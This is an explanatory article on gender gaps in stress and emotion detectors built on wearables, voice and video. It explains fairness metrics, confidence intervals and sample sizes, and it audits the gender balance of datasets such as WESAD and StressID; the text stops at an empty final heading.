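# Gender bias in automated stress and emotion recognition from body signals, voice and video

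## What stress and emotion detectors measure and how they are built

A stress or emotion detector is software that infers a person's state from measurements of the body, voice or face. Some detectors use data from consumer watches, while others use recorded phone calls or video. People can report their state more directly in a questionnaire, but nobody can fill one in every minute of the day. A wearable sensor can record all day, and *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues, 2025) is one of many papers on detecting stress from such recordings.

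A detector has a gender gap if it is right more often for men than for women, or the reverse, or if it makes different kinds of errors for each. For example, it could be wrong equally often for both but miss stress in one group and raise false alarms in the other. Following a single device from the sensor to the alert helps show where a gap could come from.

### A watch that reports stress

Google's *How we trained Fitbit’s Body Response feature to detect stress* describes a feature of the Fitbit Sense 2 smartwatch that notifies the wearer of possible stress. A sensor on the wrist tracks tiny changes in sweat all day, and the watch also records heart rate, the variation between heartbeats and skin temperature. The algorithm responds to sudden changes. For instance, a faster pulse together with cooler skin is likely to set off a notification. Because people differ at rest, the software uses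 the wearer's own data from the first month to establish a baseline. It switches itself off during exercise, which also raises heart rate. After a notification, the wearer can log how they felt, take a walk or do a breathing exercise.

To train the algorithm, Google put volunteers through a mock interview for a "dream job" and a surprise maths test, with three judges watching. Other participants then wore prototypes for a week of ordinary life and logged their stress, so the team could check whether the algorithm detected the stressful periods they had logged. The Pixel Watch 4 has the same feature, and Google acknowledges that on this watch, too, it responds to both positive and negative stress.

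### The signals

The heart supplies two of the watch's four signals. The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heartbeat most precisely, using electrodes on the skin to pick up the electrical impulse behind each beat. A watch instead uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. This amount changes as blood pulses through, but movement easily disturbs the signal. *Comparing a Fitbit Wearable to an Electrocardiogram Gold Standard as a Measure* compares a Fitbit's heart rate readings with an ECG's while volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic. Remote PPG is a cruder version that uses a camera to detect, from a distance, how the colour of the face changes very slightly with each pulse.

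Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between heartbeats. Suppose three successive gaps last 800, 840 and 780 milliseconds. Their average gives a heart rate of about 74 beats per minute. The gaps differ by 40 and then 60 milliseconds, and the root mean square of those differences, a standard HRV measure, is about 51 milliseconds. The sympathetic branch of the nervous system speeds the heart up for action, while the parasympathetic branch slows it and makes its rate vary with the breath. Under strain, the parasympathetic branch tends to become less active, and the beats become faster and more even.

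Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance as sweat glands open. The sympathetic nervous system controls those glands, so EDA is a fairly direct sign of activation. The signal has a slowly drifting level and short peaks in response to particular events.

The electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at the scalp from large numbers of brain cells acting together. Researchers usually measure the signal's strength in different frequency bands, some of which change with alertness or mental effort. The voltages are so small that a blink or a clenched jaw can obscure them.

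Voice software measures pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and timbre, the spread of energy across frequencies that makes two voices on the same note sound different. Tension in the larynx and changes in breathing alter both. Video software tracks facial muscle movements such as a raised inner brow or a pulled lip corner. Emotion has to be inferred from these movements, and the inference can be wrong because people also smile out of politeness.

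### From a recording to a score

Few companies publish every step their detectors take from signal to alert, but academic teams often do. *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 15 people who wore a chest device and a wristband while they read magazines, watched funny clips and did a stressful task. The wristband took 64 pulse readings and four skin conductance readings per second.

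Single readings mean little, so the team cut the recordings into 60-second windows, each containing 3,840 pulse readings and 240 skin conductance readings. Each window starts a quarter of a second after the previous one, so about 36 minutes of recording per person yielded roughly 133,000 windows. These provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples would, because neighbouring windows share more than 99% of their data and all the windows come from only 15 people.

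Engineers then compute a short list of numbers, or features, for each window, such as average heart rate, several measures of HRV, the number of skin conductance peaks and the slope of the temperature. They choose these features by hand, using their knowledge of physiology. In deep learning, the alternative, a neural network takes in something close to the raw signal and learns its own features during training. Of the 34 studies set in daily life that Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen reviewed in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (2026), 13 used deep learning in some form.

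Every window also needs a label, which the detector is trained to predict. Schmidt and colleagues based their labels on the protocol, so a window from the stressful task counted as stress whatever the person felt. Other projects use people's own reports or the judgement of observers. Reports usually come as ratings, and someone has to decide which ratings count as stress. Sharma and colleagues describe using either one cut-off for everybody or a separate one for each person, often that person's own average.

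Researchers then train a classifier, a program that maps features to labels. One of the simplest in the WESAD study finds the nine labelled windows most similar to a new one and gives it their most common label. Others use decision trees or a weighted sum of the features. To test whether the classifiers work on new people, the team trained them on 14 participants, tested them on the fifteenth, and repeated this with each participant left out in turn. Without such a split, windows from one person can end up in both the training data and the test data, and the classifier can score well by recognising that person. Sharma and colleagues found no explicit precaution against this in 13 of the 28 studies where it mattered.

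Many classifiers produce a score, for example from 0 to 1, and the detector reports stress when the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real stress but raises more false alarms. There is no agreed way to set the threshold. *Generalizable Machine Learning for Stress Monitoring from Wearable Devices* (Vos, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) found no single method that worked well across models. One study in the review tuned the threshold for each participant, which is hard to do in a product because it requires labelled data from every new user.

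### The Trier Social Stress Test

Google's mock interview and the stressful task in WESAD are both recognisable as versions of the Trier Social Stress Test (TSST), a laboratory procedure. *The 'Trier Social Stress Test'* (Kirschbaum, Pirke and Hellhammer, 1993) introduced it as ten minutes of anticipation followed by ten minutes of free speech and mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Later versions vary the timing. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm to study how people* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes one in which participants have three minutes to prepare, then spend five arguing that they are the best candidate for their dream job and five counting down aloud, for example from 2,023 in steps of 17. Two or three committee members in white coats watch without nodding or smiling while a camera runs. For WESAD, Schmidt and colleagues presented the panel as human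 resources specialists from the participants' own research centre and made people restart the countdown after every mistake.

The Trier Social Stress Test (TSST) is deliberately harsh so that it triggers both of the body's stress systems. The fast one releases adrenaline and drives the heart and sweat glands, and the slower, hormonal one releases cortisol. TU Dresden's *Trier Social Stress Test* explains that a challenge people can master through effort mainly activates the fast system. To activate the slower one reliably, a task has to combine the judgement of others with a lack of control, as the TSST does. According to Frisch and colleagues, cortisol rises to two or three times the level of a control condition in about 70 to 80% of participants. Labels based on the protocol also mark the other 20 to 30% as stressed.

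### Why arousal is not the same as stress

Cortisol is still the reference measure for stress, but the watch can't measure it. The signals it does record mostly follow the fast system and reflect arousal, which is how activated the body is. Psychologists often place feelings on two axes, arousal and valence, where valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Stress in the everyday sense is high in arousal and unpleasant, while excitement is just as high in arousal but pleasant. A racing heart and damp skin therefore indicate high arousal but give little indication of whether the feeling is pleasant.

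Fitbit warns that caffeine, smoking or nerves before karaoke can trigger an alert, and that the watch will miss some stress. It also points out that a person may show strong bodily signs without feeling any different, or feel very excited with little change in heart rate. Part of the problem is that "stress" has more than one meaning. Schmidt and colleagues quote a classic definition of stress as the body's nonspecific response "to any demand upon it", and by that definition the karaoke alert is correct. Someone who wants to know whether employees are overwhelmed is using the word more narrowly.

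Detectors can also mistake differences in speech and posture for stress. In WESAD, participants talked during the stressful task and sat or stood quietly during the others, and talking changes breathing. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may partly have learned to tell speaking from silence. In the Placebo-TSST, participants stand, talk aloud and do sums as they do in the TSST, but without the committee or the camera, and Frisch and colleagues report that almost nobody shows a stress response. Separating the TSST from this placebo version would be stronger evidence that a detector measures stress than separating it from twenty minutes of reading a magazine.

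### Passing states and lasting conditions

Screening for depression uses many of the same signals as stress detection, especially the voice, but it concerns a person's state over weeks rather than the last few minutes. The label usually comes from a questionnaire or a clinical interview. It applies to the person rather than to each window of data, so even a thousand windows from one patient count as one case.

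One study can combine the two uses. *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification* uses how people speak and the words they choose during the TSST. The stressor serves only to elicit speech under pressure, and the researchers want to identify a suicide risk that was present before the test.

A watch can compare its wearer today with the same wearer last week, but a screening tool at a first appointment has no earlier data on the patient, so it compares them with other people. Any average difference between women and men, such as in pitch, can then directly affect the score.

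### Sex and gender in the data

Sex is a biological category and gender a social one, and both could plausibly affect a detector. Hormones and larynx size affect the signals it measures. Upbringing and expectations affect how people show stress and whether they admit to it. Researchers cannot separate these influences in most datasets, which record sex or gender in a single field with two values.

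*Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools for Stress* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of college students, 37 of which did not report participants' sex. The review's summary table records sex mostly as "females" and "males". For one study of 1,017 participants, it lists 496 males and 454 females, leaving 67 people unaccounted for. Only one participant in the table is listed as "nonbinary", in a study of 20.

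Trans people do not appear as a group in these data. A trans woman might be recorded as a woman or a man, depending on how the form worded the question and how she answered it. Nobody can use such data to calculate how often a detector is wrong for trans or non-binary people, and a finding about "women" and "men" may not apply to them. For example, taking testosterone usually lowers a person's voice.

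### Where a gender gap can enter

The WESAD dataset contains data from twelve men and three women. Each time the researchers tested their classifier on one of the women, they had trained it on the twelve men and the other two women, so the men's data largely determined the patterns it learned.

Recruiting men and women in equal numbers would not be enough to remove bias, because their signals may differ. Men's voices are lower on average, so a system that treats high pitch as a sign of agitation starts from a higher baseline for women. A personal baseline like Fitbit's corrects for differences in resting level, but not for differences in how strongly the body reacts or which signal reacts most.

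Labels can introduce a gender gap even when men's and women's signals are identical. If men rate their stress lower than women do under the same strain, a classifier trained on those ratings will reproduce the difference. The same happens if observers label the same frown as anger in a man and sadness in a woman. If the test data is labeled the same way, the biased predictions will be counted as correct.

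Finally, the choice of threshold affects how often the detector misses stress in women and in men. In an invented example, stressed women's scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 and stressed men's from 0.6 to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags one quarter of the stressed women and three quarters of the stressed men. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 flags all of them, which removes the gap in missed stress without changing the classifier. But it also causes more false alarms, which may not fall equally on women and men.

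## How to measure a gender gap and how many people the test needs

To check whether a detector works equally well for women and men, a tester runs it on people whose state is known and counts its errors for each gender. Several formulas turn those counts into a single figure for the gender gap, and the same detector can look fair by one formula and biased by another. Chance can also affect the result, because many test groups are small.

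### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester tries a detector on 400 people: 100 stressed men, 100 calm men, 100 stressed women and 100 calm women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed and flagged | 80 | 65 |
| Stressed but missed | 20 | 35 |
| Calm but flagged | 20 | 30 |
| Calm and not flagged | 80 | 70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Share flagged | 0.50 | 0.475 |

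Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, covers only the stressed people, and specificity only the calm ones:

sensitivity = stressed people flagged ÷ all stressed people

specificity = calm people not flagged ÷ all calm people

The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, so it is 0.20 for men and 0.30 for women.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.80 for men and 0.675 for women. It is a poor way to compare groups because it depends on the share of each group that was stressed. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that overall error can differ between groups even when both error rates are identical. For example, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.81 for women and 0.69 for men if 70% of the women and 30% of the men in the test were stressed.

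### Three measures of the gap

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced two criteria that avoid this problem. A detector meets "equal opportunity" if its sensitivity is the same in both groups. It meets "equalised odds" if its false positive rate is the same as well. The gap measures give the distance from each criterion:

equal opportunity gap = |sensitivity for men − sensitivity for women| = |0.80 − 0.65| = 0.15

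equalised odds gap = ½ × (|difference in sensitivity| + |difference in false positive rate|) = ½ × (0.15 + 0.10) = 0.125

The second formula varies between papers. *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (Shelke, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the two differences, as here. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, uses the larger difference, which would be 0.15. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check which version each used.

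The disparate impact ratio ignores whether the flags were right:

disparate impact ratio = share of women flagged ÷ share of men flagged = 0.475 ÷ 0.50 = 0.95

A value of 1 means that the detector flags both groups equally often. Hardt and colleagues mention an "80% rule" from the legal literature, under which a ratio of 0.8 or less is a sign of discrimination. The example passes easily, although the detector misses 35 stressed women and only 20 stressed men. Extra false alarms among calm women nearly offset the extra missed cases. Hardt and colleagues object to this kind of parity because a system can meet it by selecting the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, as long as the totals match.

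The ratio also changes with how common stress is. Half the people in the example were stressed. If the same detector ran in daily life and only one moment in ten was stressful, it would flag 26% of men's moments and 33.5% of women's, a ratio of 1.29. The detector would then seem to flag women too often, although its sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Even a perfect detector has a ratio of 1.5 if 60% of the women and 40% of the men are stressed.

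Researchers must also choose whether to report the gap as a difference or a ratio. In the example, women's sensitivity is 81% of men's, but their rate of missed stress is 1.75 times as high, and both figures describe the same 15 people. Hutiri, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *As Biased as You Measure*, found that such choices strongly influence the conclusions of bias studies in speaker verification, where software checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. They recommend ratios when the rates are small. False positive rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point, but a watch that checks its wearer 100 times a day would give one group twice as many false alarms.

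Deciding whether missed cases or false alarms matter more takes judgment that no formula can replace. Roy and colleagues base the decision on what happens after an alert and how much harm each error does. For a hospital sepsis alarm, where delay can kill, they would compare missed cases between groups at a fixed rate of alarms. A stress detector that leads to an offer of help calls for a similar emphasis on missed cases. If the alert counts against the person, false alarms deserve at least as much attention.

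### The detector that always reports stress

A program that ignores its sensors and reports stress for everybody has a sensitivity of 1 and a false positive rate of 1 for both women and men. Its equal opportunity gap and equalised odds gap are therefore 0, and its disparate impact ratio is 1. The program is perfectly fair by all three measures, but it is useless because it can't tell who is stressed.

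A detector that reports stress every time can look fairly accurate. Shelke and colleagues used video of 53 people from StressID, a public dataset, and 37 of them were labelled "stressed". Always reporting stress would be right for 70% of the 53 people, or 28 of 40 men and 9 of 13 women. In one setting on StressID, a method the team compared with its own had an average equal opportunity gap of 0.008 but was right only 54% of the time. A small gap means little unless we know how well the detector performs for each group. Lin and colleagues likewise warn that a narrow gap is not fairness if performance is poor for everyone.

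### One threshold, unequal errors

The gaps so far describe a detector at one threshold. The AUROC describes the scores behind it. For women, it is the chance that a randomly chosen stressed woman scores higher than a randomly chosen calm woman, with ties counting as half:

AUROC for women = P(score of a stressed woman > score of a calm woman)

The AUROC for men compares men with men in the same way, and the gender gap is the difference between the two AUROCs. The always-"stressed" program gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 for each gender.

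The AUROC for each gender doesn't compare women's scores with men's, so it can be the same for both even when a shared threshold produces different error rates. For example, a detector might score stress from 0 to 100, and its scores might follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Calm men average 40 and stressed men 60, while women average 5 points lower in each state (35 and 55). The AUROC is 0.92 for both genders, but a threshold of 50 catches 84% of stressed men and only 69% of stressed women. It also raises false alarms for 16% of calm men and 7% of calm women.

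If one group's scores are shifted down by some amount, a shared threshold has the same effect as raising that group's threshold by that amount. For example, if women's scores are shifted down by 5 points, women at a threshold of 50 have the error rates that men would have at 55. Such a shift can arise when engineers scale everyone's data by the same average. Uendes, Antonides and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* that their scaling could cause more false alarms for people with a high resting heart rate.

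Comparing missed stress with false alarms helps to tell whether a group's scores are only shifted or the detector is worse at separating stressed from unstressed people in that group. If the scores are shifted down, the detector misses more stress in that group but also raises fewer false alarms. In the earlier example of 400 people, the detector both missed more stress and raised more false alarms among women. If those scores followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC would be about 0.88 for men and 0.74 for women, so no threshold could give women the men's error rates.

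Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 in the bell-curve example nearly closes the equal opportunity gap, but the detector then flags 84% of calm men and 69% of calm women. A company could truthfully advertise equal sensitivity at that setting. Plotting both error rates for each gender across all thresholds shows this tradeoff.

### What a score means in each group

Some products display a score or a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a score is well calibrated if about 70% of the moments with a score near 0.7 really are stressful. To measure this by gender, a tester sorts women's cases into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with the share of cases that were actually stressful, and then does the same for men:

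calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of the group's cases in the bin) × |share actually stressed − average score|

If 100 women and 100 men all score 0.7, and 55 of the women and 70 of the men are stressed, the calibration error is 0.15 for women and 0 for men. The software's scores are too high for women. The result can depend on how the tester divides the scores into bins, so Roy and colleagues calculate it both with bins of equal width and with bins holding equal numbers of cases. They also report the error in the worst bin, because an average can hide one range of scores that is badly wrong.

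Good calibration can conflict with equal error rates. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 for both women and men, and 40% of women but 20% of men are stressed. An alert is then right 73% of the time for women and 50% of the time for men. Lin and colleagues cite a proof that when a condition is more common in one group, no score can be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates at every threshold, unless it classifies every case correctly.

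### How much nine women can show

Hardt and colleagues assumed that the true rates were known. Stress studies rarely have enough people to ignore sampling error in this way. In the StressID videos, each person talks for about a minute about their strengths and weaknesses. Only 13 of the 53 people are women, of whom nine are labelled stressed and four are not.

Suppose a detector catches seven of the nine stressed women, a sensitivity of 78%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small groups. For a proportion p among n people, with z = 1.96, it is:

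(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If the detector identifies seven of nine stressed women, the interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.45 to 0.94, so it might miss anywhere from about 6% to 55% of stressed women. Its specificity is even less certain because the test includes only four unstressed women. If the detector classifies all four correctly, the interval still runs from 0.51 to 1.

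Now suppose the same detector catches 22 of the 28 stressed men, or 79%. The measured gap is less than one percentage point, but combining the two Wilson intervals by Newcombe's method gives a range from 23 points in the women's favour to 35 points in the men's, so finding "no gap" in a group this small is compatible with a very large true gap.

Shelke and colleagues designed their method to reduce gender gaps, and their headline result is an equal opportunity gap of 0.06 on StressID. But detecting stress in one more or one fewer of the nine stressed women would change the sensitivity for women by 0.11. The gap varied widely on the team's own dataset of 128 students, which includes 21 stressed women. It was 0.060 when the software had one labelled example per class to adapt to, 0.429 with three and 0.012 with five, which looks like noise. The results table gives no false positive rates by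 gender, but these would have meant little for StressID, which has only four unstressed women.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that for a very small group, even the most extreme result may not be statistically significant. If a detector raises false alarms for half of all calm people, and the test includes only four calm women, the chance that it flags all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% limit.

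Small groups also tend to exaggerate the gap. An absolute difference can't be negative, so random errors in either direction push it up. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proved this for several common summaries of the differences between groups. With nine stressed women and 28 stressed men, a detector with a true sensitivity of 80% for both would show an average absolute gap of about 12 percentage points. The paper also reanalysed a standard income dataset, where the usual measures indicated significant disparities that were no longer significant after correcting for this effect. With only two groups, reporting the signed difference, women minus men, avoids the problem because its errors cancel out on average. The sign also shows which group is worse off.

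### How many people are enough

A planner has to decide in advance how small a gap the test should be able to find. Power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap is real, and 80% is a common target. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of stressed people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. If one group's sensitivity is 80%, the formula gives these numbers:

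| Sensitivity in the other group | Stressed people needed per group |
|---|---|
| 75% | about 1,090 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 65% | about 135 |
| 60% | about 80 |

Halving the gap a test needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. With the nine women and 28 men in StressID, a detector that caught 80% of stressed men would have to catch only about a third of stressed women for the test to reach 80% power.

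These are numbers of stressed people, not of participants. Roy and colleagues emphasize that the number of positive cases in the smaller group limits a comparison of sensitivity. In a laboratory, one participant can supply both a stressful and a calm period. But if the label is an illness that affects one person in ten, finding 290 cases per group means testing about 2,900 women and 2,900 men.

Roy and colleagues also simulated audits of 16 diseases across 15 characteristics, such as sex, income and housing, so they knew the true gaps. How often a characteristic produced a significant result correlated with the size of its gap at 0.56, and at 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the sample could have detected. Significance therefore depended partly on group size, so an audit could find no significant gap because the group was too small.

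This uncertainty also affects pass-or-fail verdicts. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes audits of the same models under different numerical settings, with a pass mark of 0.05 for the gap. Of the 17 verdicts where the gap's confidence interval included 0.05, six flipped when the settings changed, while none of the other 43 did.

### Why thousands of windows are not thousands of people

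Cutting recordings into windows can make a stress study seem to have far more data than it does. Uendes and colleagues had 31,408 half-minute windows of heart recordings, but only 127 participants, 26 of them in the test set. If a woman's heart barely reacts to stress, the detector may miss all of her stressful windows, and after the first few misses, the rest add almost no new information.

The team's better model had a sensitivity of 0.80. Going by the dataset's averages, the 26 test participants supplied about 2,900 stressful windows. Treating those as independent would give an interval of 0.79 to 0.81. Uendes and colleagues took the grouping into account and obtained 0.70 to 0.89, which is more than six times as wide. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that the windows are worth:

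effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of windows, m the number per person and ρ the correlation between two windows from the same person. The width of the reported interval corresponds to about 67 independent observations and a ρ of about 0.38. Recording the same 26 people for ten times as long would raise the effective number of observations only to about 68, whereas recruiting twice as many people would double it.

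The team's method was a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. The essential step is to draw people, not windows. For a gender gap, it works as follows:

1. From the women in the test set, draw as many women as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the men.
2. Include all the windows of each person drawn, and include them twice for a person drawn twice.
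3. Calculate the sensitivity for each gender and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this, for example 2,000 times as Uendes and colleagues did. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

The same dependence rules out some standard tests. Uendes and colleagues avoided the DeLong test, a common way to compare two AUROCs, because it assumes independent samples. Medical records need the same care because one patient can have several hospital stays. In one comparison in *Same Model, Different People*, the sensitivity figures are based on 43 and 31 stays from only 38 and 24 patients.

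Resampling can't make up for having too few people. If a detector catches all nine stressed women, every new sample drawn from them also shows a sensitivity of 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 70% to 100%. Training the software several times and reporting the spread, as Shelke and colleagues did with five runs, isn't enough either. That spread reflects the randomness of training and testing on one set of participants, and a new group of women could still give a different result.

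Uendes and colleagues studied 71 women and 56 men but give no results by sex in their article. Their test set had 26 people, so the interval for each sex would have been even wider.

### Modelling several attributes at once

Gap measures compare groups along one attribute at a time. If the women in a dataset are also older than the men, a gap between women and men could be due to age. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) proposes a measure called weighted attribute fairness, which considers sex, age, race and ethnicity together.

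Their method uses two models. The first gives each speech clip a probability for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral speech and sadness. For each of these, the researchers calculate an error, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the right emotion or a high probability to a wrong one. They then train a second model to predict those errors from the speaker's attributes and 100 numbers that describe the sound of the speech. An attribute's fairness score is its weight in the second model. A score of 0 means that the attribute is unrelated to the error once the others are taken into account. The team coded men as 1 and women as −1, so a positive score means larger errors for men and a negative score means larger errors for women.

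They applied this to two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, which they had trained further on CREMA-D, a dataset of 7,442 clips of actors expressing emotions. The scores for sex were:

| Emotion | HuBERT | WavLM |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 |

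Ogunnubi and colleagues conclude that both models mostly disadvantage women, who have the larger errors for four of the six categories. But the largest scores, for happiness and fear, are against men. The columns add up to 0.039 and 0.072, so the total bias is slightly against men. The table could reasonably be summarized as showing bias against either gender, which is a good reason to report every emotion separately.

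The evidence for the new measure is modest. On artificial data with a known bias, its correlation with the true dependence between attribute and error was 0.82, compared with 0.59 for equal opportunity. But the correlation for the ordinary false positive rate was almost as strong, at −0.79, and that rate did as well as the new measure when the team compared only rankings. The happiness score also mixes two problems, because it rises both when the model misses happiness in men and when it detects happiness in men who are expressing something else. If the final score is a simple sum of weights, as the team's diagram suggests, it can't capture an error that affects only people with a particular combination of attributes, such as older women.

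The CREMA-D result is at most suggestive. The team split the clips at random within each emotion and does not mention keeping speakers apart, so the same actors could be in both the training and the test data. The team also reports no confidence intervals. Four attributes and six emotions produce 24 scores per model, and some will be well away from zero by chance.

### What a report by gender should contain

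A reader should be able to recalculate the gap and judge how far to trust it. That requires:

- the number of women and of men in the test set, with and without the condition, counted as people and not only as windows;
- how the researchers recorded sex or gender, and what happened to people outside the two categories;
- confirmation that nobody was in both the training and the test data;
- sensitivity and specificity for each gender at the threshold the product will use, and how the developers chose that threshold;
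- the signed difference for each rate, with a confidence interval that treats the person as the unit;
- AUROC for each gender, and calibration too if users will see a score;
- the result of always giving the most common answer, for comparison;
- the largest gap the researchers would accept, fixed before the test, and the smallest one their sample could detect.

For the example of 400 people, the main result would read: "The detector caught 65 of 100 stressed women and 80 of 100 stressed men, a difference of −15 percentage points (95% interval −27 to −3). It raised false alarms for 30 of 100 calm women and 20 of 100 calm men, a difference of +10 points (−2 to +22)." The gap in detected stress is probably real, though it could be small, and the gap in false alarms could be due to chance.

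## Who was recorded: men and women in the training data

Most researchers who build stress detectors use recordings published by another team instead of recruiting participants. Sathyanarayana and colleagues reviewed 134 studies of college students and found that 84 used published recordings. Of those, 67 used WESAD, the dataset with twelve men and three women, so half of the studies in the review depend, at least in part, on the same three women. *From Stress to Affect* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions with wearable sensors, still uses WESAD as one of its two benchmarks.

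### Eight public datasets

The table below shows how many women and men are in some of the main public datasets. For three of them, the counts come from the teams that made the recordings. Schmidt and colleagues recorded WESAD, and Shelke and colleagues recorded SAVSD, the set of 128 students. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2020) lists the gender of each of its 32 participants.

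The other counts are second-hand. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, audited the data that researchers use to measure pulse from video. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of clinical interviews.

| Dataset | Signals | Stressor or task | Women | Men | Source of the count |
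|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Heart, skin, breathing, muscle tension, temperature | Trier Social Stress Test | 3 | 12 | Schmidt and colleagues |
| DEAP | EEG, skin, pulse, face video | Watching music videos | 16 | 16 | Bondarenko and colleagues |
| K-EmoCon | EEG, heart, skin, voice, video | Ten-minute debate in pairs | 12 | 20 | Park and colleagues |
| StressID (video part) | Video and voice | One-minute speech about oneself | 13 | 40 | Shelke and colleagues |
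| UBFC-Phys | Face video, wristband | Speech and mental arithmetic | 46 | 10 | Bondarenko and colleagues |
| SAVSD | Video and voice | Two-minute speech | 34 | 94 | Shelke and colleagues |
| AVD | Video and voice | Speech of at least 2.5 minutes | 35 | 66 | Shelke and colleagues |
| DAIC-WOZ | Recorded interviews | Clinical interview | 85 | 101 | Junias and colleagues |

For SWELL-KW, a workplace dataset with 25 participants, Shelke and colleagues give no numbers by gender.

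Six of the eight datasets have more men than women, but UBFC-Phys has almost five women for every man. Among the other video datasets that Bondarenko and colleagues examined, BP4D+ also has more women (82 to 58), but it appeared in fewer than 5% of the 100 studies in the audit. UBFC-rPPG appeared in 26%, PURE in 17% and COHFACE in 11%. Together, those three datasets contain 25 women and 67 men.

In *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) list the percentage of women in 25 emotion datasets of speech, faces, gestures and body signals. Together, the datasets include about 545 women among 1,086 people, almost exactly half. But developers often train on one dataset at a time, and the percentage of women in each ranges from 0 to 100. In eight of the 25, women make up less than 40% or more than 60% of the participants. The datasets at the two extremes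 are very small, with film clips of two men in one and facial expressions from ten women in the other.

### Is the whole field skewed towards men?

Much of the field's male skew comes from the popularity of one small dataset, WESAD, which recorded twelve men and three women. Sathyanarayana and colleagues conclude in their review that most studies reporting sex had more men than women. The imbalance is much smaller among the people recorded, because just over half of the studies with numbers by sex in the review's table list the same fifteen people from WESAD. Of the remaining 44 studies, 22 had more men, 20 had more women and two had equal numbers. Some of these 44 may also include WESAD's data, since several list its mean age beside a different number of people.

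This makes the problem easier to fix, because researchers could choose other data. It also means that the 67 papers on WESAD are not independent tests on women, because they all use data from the same three. If one of these women has an unusual stress response, it affects the results of all 67 papers.

New recordings don't always correct the imbalance. Schreiber and colleagues published a wearable stress dataset in 2025 with 18 men and three women. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) described a stress experiment with 20 men and 25 women, all of them Google employees. Balance therefore seems achievable, even at a technology company, where equal numbers can be harder to find.

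### How recruitment produces the imbalance

Researchers tend to record whoever is nearby. Schmidt and colleagues recruited graduate students at a Bosch corporate research site, and three of their 15 participants were women. If half of the available students had been women, a random draw of 15 would have included three or fewer women less than 2% of the time. Either there were few women at the site or few of them volunteered.

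Park and colleagues recruited participants through a notice on an online student board at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea. They had to debate in English whether the country should accept Yemeni refugees on Jeju Island. Volunteers for such a study don't mind arguing with a stranger on camera, and they may handle the stress better than people who didn't volunteer.

The team then paired people at random, based on when they were free. Six pairs were made up of two men, two of two women, and eight of a man and a woman. Eight of the 12 women debated with a man, but only eight of the 20 men debated with a woman. Any difference between women's and men's emotions in these recordings could partly reflect the gender of their debate partners.

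Datasets recorded in workplaces reflect the ratio of men to women who work there. The real-life studies that Sharma and colleagues reviewed include recordings of police officers, soldiers, office workers and hospital staff. If everyone recorded is of one sex, as on a ward where all the nurses are women or in an all-male army unit, the dataset can't show how well a detector works for the other sex. Some student samples are also single-sex, such as the samples of 95 men, 60 men and 168 women that Sathyanarayana and colleagues list. Readers usually can't tell why a sample is skewed, because only nine of the 134 studies described how they recruited people.

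### Whom the exclusion rules leave out

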